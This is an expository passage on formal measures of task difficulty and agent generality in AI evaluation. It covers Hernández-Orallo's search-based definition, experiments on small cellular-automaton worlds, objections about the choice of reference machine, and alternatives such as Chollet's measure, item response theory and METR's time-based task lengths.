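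$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

and generality as 1 divided by the spread. If an agent passes everything up to some difficulty and nothing above it, its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Such an agent is also predictable: if it can do one task, it can do every easier one.

For comparisons between different scales, they convert generality to a range from −1 to 1. Three imaginary agents with the same capability, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how this works:

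| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fails everything up to 5, passes everything above | 5 | 7.07 | −1 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to 13 sets of results from people, animals and machines. Six of these used difficulty values calculated from features of the questions:

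| Test | Subjects | Basis of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Kt | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
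| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises | 419 programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The other seven, which included chess programs, video games and tests of apes, based difficulty on the results of other agents.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that general intelligence shows more strongly in less able groups. If the same were true of this measure, generality would fall as capability rose. This pattern appeared clearly only in the first iris comparison, and it disappeared when the researchers measured difficulty differently. They also caution that the very high correlation for object recognition may result from the experimental set-up, which covered only a small range of difficulties.

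The letter series show most clearly why it is useful to measure generality. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series with such progressions but failed simple ones with other patterns. A total score would have hidden this weakness, which is typical of specialised programs.

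However, high generality doesn't guarantee that an agent can do many kinds of task. The paper plots results from an older experiment that compared people with programs using Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The programs had about the same capability as the people and were more general. Hernández-Orallo had already acknowledged that this experiment failed to show the real difference between them, probably because its tasks had only simple patterns, no noise and no social behaviour.

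None of the 13 comparisons used the full definition of difficulty with verification trials. Only the letter series used Kt, and the human answers came from the original C-test, so they don't provide independent support for it.

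## Estimating difficulty in practice, and the objections to the definition

The difficulty of a task depends on its best policy, which testers rarely know. Any acceptable policy they do know gives an upper limit on the difficulty, because the best one takes no more effort to find. But this limit can be far too high. If the known policy is a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, testers can conclude only that the length term is at most a little over 16 billion bits. To find a lower limit, they would have to rule out every policy that takes less effort than that limit, which generally means running the search.

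A blind search soon becomes infeasible as difficulty grows. In a year, a computer that runs $10^{18}$ steps per second could cover difficulties up to about 83. A 200-bit policy is only as long as 25 characters of plain text, but finding it could take the same computer $10^{35}$ years.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, points out that testers can calculate a task's difficulty long before the test and reuse the result, as psychologists do with banks of questions graded by difficulty. This only helps if the calculation finishes, so he tried it in a very small world.

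### Estimating difficulty in small worlds

The world is a row of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule recalculates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules defines a different task. The agent occupies one cell and can change that cell's value or move to another cell. It earns more reward when more of the nearby cells contain 1.

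Hernández-Orallo tested four of the rules with 1,900 random policies, and then with 9,500. Each policy had up to 20 instructions from a language without loops, so it was sure to stop. He estimated each policy's complexity by simplifying and compressing it, and did not count running time.

He then measured difficulty in two ways. The first was the complexity of the simplest policy that achieved the best score in the sample. The second was the number of policies a searcher must draw at random, favouring simple ones, to have an even chance of finding an acceptable one. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of this second number. A tolerance of 25% means that a policy may fall short of the best score by a quarter of the gap between the average and the best. The first value in each cell comes from the small sample and the second from the large one.

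| Rule | Simplest best policy | Draws (log), no tolerance | Draws (log), 25% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 3, 5 | 4.88, 5.44 | 3.55, 3.68 |
| 110 | 7, 15 | 8.90, 12.42 | 3.10, 8.87 |
| 122 | 5, 5 | 8.01, 8.73 | 7.38, 7.55 |
| 164 | 7, 7 | 8.81, 10.54 | 8.34, 9.39 |

Hernández-Orallo concluded that the first measure was clearly not robust. Under rule 110, the measure doubled because the larger sample contained a better but more complex policy, which scored 0.81 instead of 0.74.

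He considered the second measure more robust, but it has a similar problem. With a tolerance of 25%, the searcher needs about 55 times as many draws for rule 110 in the large sample as in the small one. The higher best score in the large sample raised the threshold from about 0.70 to 0.75, so even the best policy in the small sample would have failed. The searcher also never draws the same policy twice, so a sample of 1,900 can't give a value above 10.9.

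With no tolerance, though, the four rules have the same order of difficulty in both samples. This order differs from the one other researchers found by compressing the patterns the rules produce without an agent. Rule 164 produces the simplest patterns of the four, but it is harder for an agent than rules 184 and 122. This supports measuring the policy instead of the task.

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) extended the experiment to all 256 rules. He took the difficulty of each rule to be the length of the shortest acceptable policy among 400 random ones. This is only an upper limit, since a shorter policy may exist outside the sample. He again left out running time, which in this language depends directly on length. With at most 20 possible lengths for 256 rules, many rules tied, and he ordered the tied rules at random.

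He used these values to test whether agents' results on different tasks correlate less among more able agents, as Spearman's law predicts. When he gave harder tasks to more able agents, the correlations rose very slightly with ability, so he found no support for the law. But he had set the tolerance for each rule so that the best 10% of agents passed. The tolerance therefore depended on a population of agents, and the definition was supposed to avoid that dependence.

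The same study covered 23 programs from a video-game competition. The games' own levels did not form a suitable difficulty scale, so Hernández-Orallo derived one from the programs' results. He still recommends basing difficulty on policies wherever possible.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a policy depends on the language we write it in. If a new reference machine makes the best policy $c$ bits longer, the search effort grows by a factor of $2^c$, so ten extra bits mean about a thousand times as many steps.

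The theory limits how far changing the machine can move the difficulty values, but they need not all move by the same amount. If the limit is 15 bits in either direction, a task of difficulty 20 could rise to 35 while one of difficulty 40 falls to 25, which reverses their order.

Hernández-Orallo replies that large difficulties are more stable than probabilities calculated from them. A change from 200 to 210 bits raises the difficulty by 5% but divides the weight $2^{-K}$ by 1,024. His approach should therefore be less sensitive to the choice of machine than Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which uses these weights.

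Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how sensitive universal intelligence is to the choice of prior. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Normally it has the highest possible universal intelligence. They choose an arbitrary policy and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

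Leike and Hutter then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. AIXI now follows the arbitrary policy because it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates, unless the policy's own expected reward is already close to zero. If intelligence is measured with a suitably different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

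Their proof doesn't apply to the difficulty of a single task, which isn't a weighted sum over environments, but a contrived machine can distort difficulty too. For example, a machine could run one particular 60-bit policy whenever its program starts with a 0, and otherwise skip the first digit and run the rest as usual. That policy is now one bit long, and every other policy is one bit longer than before. If a task had a difficulty of 80 because of that policy, its difficulty drops to 21, while the difficulty of other tasks rises by at most one bit.

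Hernández-Orallo's tests are also partly open to Leike and Hutter's objection. He suggests using the weights $2^{-K}$ to choose among tasks of equal difficulty, so a contrived machine could make the tester choose the same task almost every time. We could insist on a natural machine, but Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight to the question of which machines are natural.

The reply about large values also gives little help with the difficulties calculated so far, because they are small. Those in the C-test run from 7 to 14, and the simplest best policies in the table have complexities between 3 and 15. Hernández-Orallo warned in 2013 that the choice of machine can matter a great deal for small objects, and he pointed to newer ways of estimating complexity that depend less on it.

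### Searching with experience

People and learning programs don't search blindly. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that an agent whose policy does well will usually modify it instead of trying an unrelated one. He kept the blind search because there are infinitely many ways to guide a search, each would give different difficulty values, and he thought averaging over all of them would be infeasible.

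The blind search can still find policies that learn during the trials, such as the one that copies a text after seeing it. But the search itself starts without the knowledge that a real agent brings from earlier tasks.

We can include this knowledge by giving each policy a probability $P(\pi)$ that reflects the agent's experience. The difficulty for that agent is then

$$\min_{\pi \text{ acceptable for } \mu} \left[\, -\log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) + \log_2 B(\pi,\mu) \,\right]$$

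The blind search is the special case where $P(\pi) = 2^{-L(\pi)}$. The proof for Levin search still works if each policy gets $2^i P(\pi)$ steps in phase $i$, because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

If the best policy for a task is 40 bits long, but experience has raised its probability to $2^{-10}$, the first term falls from 40 to 10 and the search takes $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times fewer steps. The Perl program that did well on IQ tests had a similar advantage, because its programmers had given it the common patterns.

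At most 1,024 policies can have a probability of $2^{-10}$, so an agent can't favour every policy at once. Experience can therefore make an unfamiliar task harder than it would be for a blind search. An agent can limit this increase by averaging each policy's learned probability with its blind-search probability, $2^{-L}$. Each policy then keeps at least half of its blind-search probability, so experience adds at most one bit to the difficulty of any task.

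In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) study how much time experience can save when an agent can check its solutions. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution, which is the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. To save 30 bits in our example, the data must contain 30 bits of information about the policy.

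The saving also can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. If a 20-bit program describes that process, no amount of data from it can save 30 bits. Achille and Soatto therefore argue that agents have the most to learn from complex sources, even though theories of learning usually favour simple ones.

With unlimited time, an agent could solve any task whose solutions can be checked by brute force, without learning anything. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation, which fits Hernández-Orallo's emphasis on effort. Their results also imply that the effort depends on what the agent has already learned. A task's difficulty for an agent starting from scratch may therefore be a poor guide to whether a system with a lot of relevant training will succeed.

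### Counting only the best policy

Hernández-Orallo concedes that his definition considers only the best policy and ignores how many others are acceptable. Suppose one task has a single acceptable policy, 30 bits long, while another has 1,024 acceptable policies of that length, all equally fast and easy to verify. Both tasks have the same difficulty under the definition, but a searcher who draws each policy with probability $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits, needs about $2^{30}$ draws on average for the first task and only $2^{20}$ for the second.

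For Levin search itself, the extra policies matter much less. The search reaches all of them in the same phase, and the earlier phases together can take almost as many steps as that phase. Finding a policy early in the phase therefore saves only about half the total effort.

The best policy alone thus gives a good estimate of the effort Levin search needs, but it can give a poor estimate for a random search. The second measure in the cellular-automaton experiment doesn't have this problem, because it counts random draws. In that paper, Hernández-Orallo started from the idea that a task is easy if many simple policies do well on it.

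### Making difficulty relative to the agent

If experience changes the search effort, difficulty may belong to a task and an agent together. A group at Reykjavik University has developed this view. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) compare AI testers with aeronautical engineers, who can calculate how stronger wind will affect an aircraft. They want a similar theory of tasks, based on physical quantities such as time and energy. It would include the agent's body, because that limits what the agent can sense and do, but not its mind.

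Thórisson and colleagues suggest comparing the number of action sequences that solve a task with the number of all possible sequences. This gives the chance that an agent acting at random will succeed. This comparison can make a simple task look extremely hard. If an agent has to press the left of two buttons 1,000 times in a row, random presses succeed with probability $2^{-1000}$, but a very short policy solves the task. Hernández-Orallo's experiment also included 100 random agents, whose scores differed so little that he thought they revealed nothing about the structure of the problem.

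Thórisson and colleagues cite *Stochastic Tasks* only in a footnote, as an example of research that analyses some properties of tasks without going beyond complexity and difficulty. They want a theory that can also break tasks into parts and build new ones, but they don't argue that the definition is wrong.

Members of the group later separated a task's intricacy from its difficulty. In *About the Intricacy of Tasks*, Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues (2021) define intricacy as a measure of how physically complicated a task is, regardless of who performs it. Difficulty then depends on both the task's intricacy and what the learner knows. They cite *The Measure of All Minds* but write that no such measure of intricacy existed yet.

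Belenchia's master's thesis, *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (2021), gives several ways to measure intricacy. Belenchia prefers to count the causal relationships that an agent needs to know to reach the goal. He calls difficulty a "cross product" of task and agent, but gives no formula for calculating it. Difficulty falls as the agent learns, and it reaches zero when the agent can perform the task repeatedly without error. The thesis's history of task analysis doesn't mention Hernández-Orallo.

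In one of Belenchia's examples, an agent has to turn on a light by finding the right combination of three switches, out of eight possible. Adding 997 switches that do nothing leaves the intricacy unchanged, but the task becomes harder for an agent that doesn't know which switches matter.

Under Hernández-Orallo's definition, the extra switches can also add to the difficulty. An agent that sets all 1,000 at random has a one in eight chance of getting the important three right on each attempt. It needs no more attempts than before, but each attempt involves 1,000 switches instead of three, which adds about eight bits if the steps increase in proportion. An agent that tries to identify the important switches first may need far longer, but this doesn't affect the difficulty because the definition counts only the best policy.

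In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet relates difficulty to training. He takes the shortest program that does best on the training examples and asks how much must be added to it to reach the required skill on the test. Generalisation difficulty, in his terms, is the amount added divided by the length of the shortest program with that skill. If the shortest program with the required skill is 100 bits long and 30 bits must be added to the training solution, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3.

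Chollet's measure is close to Hernández-Orallo's, since both depend on the shortest program that is good enough. But Chollet's has no term for running time, and its value changes with the training examples. Chollet accounts separately for the knowledge built into the system.

### Measuring difficulty with people and populations

Because the best policy is so hard to find, testers usually measure difficulty in other ways. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates it from the answers of a population. A common version gives the probability that a person or program of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly:

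$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty, $a$ determines how steeply the probability rises with ability, and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with four options, $c$ is 0.25. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, an agent of ability 2 succeeds 62.5% of the time and one of ability 4 about 91%.

The model can predict an agent's success on questions the agent hasn't seen, as long as enough others have answered them. But a new question has no difficulty value until agents have tried it. The values also depend on the agents sampled, which was Hernández-Orallo's original objection to using populations of machines. He still considers the method suitable for some AI evaluations, and he and Martínez-Plumed have applied it to Atari games.

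Hernández-Orallo has also worked on a method that can grade new questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning or specialised knowledge. A language model assigns each question a level on every scale, following written descriptions. The researchers then estimate the abilities of 15 language models by comparing these levels with each model's results.

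The levels predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. But people wrote the descriptions, and the levels are judgments of how demanding a question looks. A question may be rated as needing a lot of reasoning and still be easy for a program that uses a shortcut.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers plot a model's success rate against the logarithm of this time and find the task length at which the rate is 50%. The logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks.

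This measure is a logarithm of effort, like Hernández-Orallo's difficulty, so doubling the time adds one bit. But the effort is a trained person's, so the measure depends on what people already know. It doesn't work for tasks that nobody can complete, and very long tasks are expensive to time. It also counts routine work as difficulty. Copying a thousand addresses by hand takes a person hours, but the policy is short and a computer can run it in a fraction of a second.
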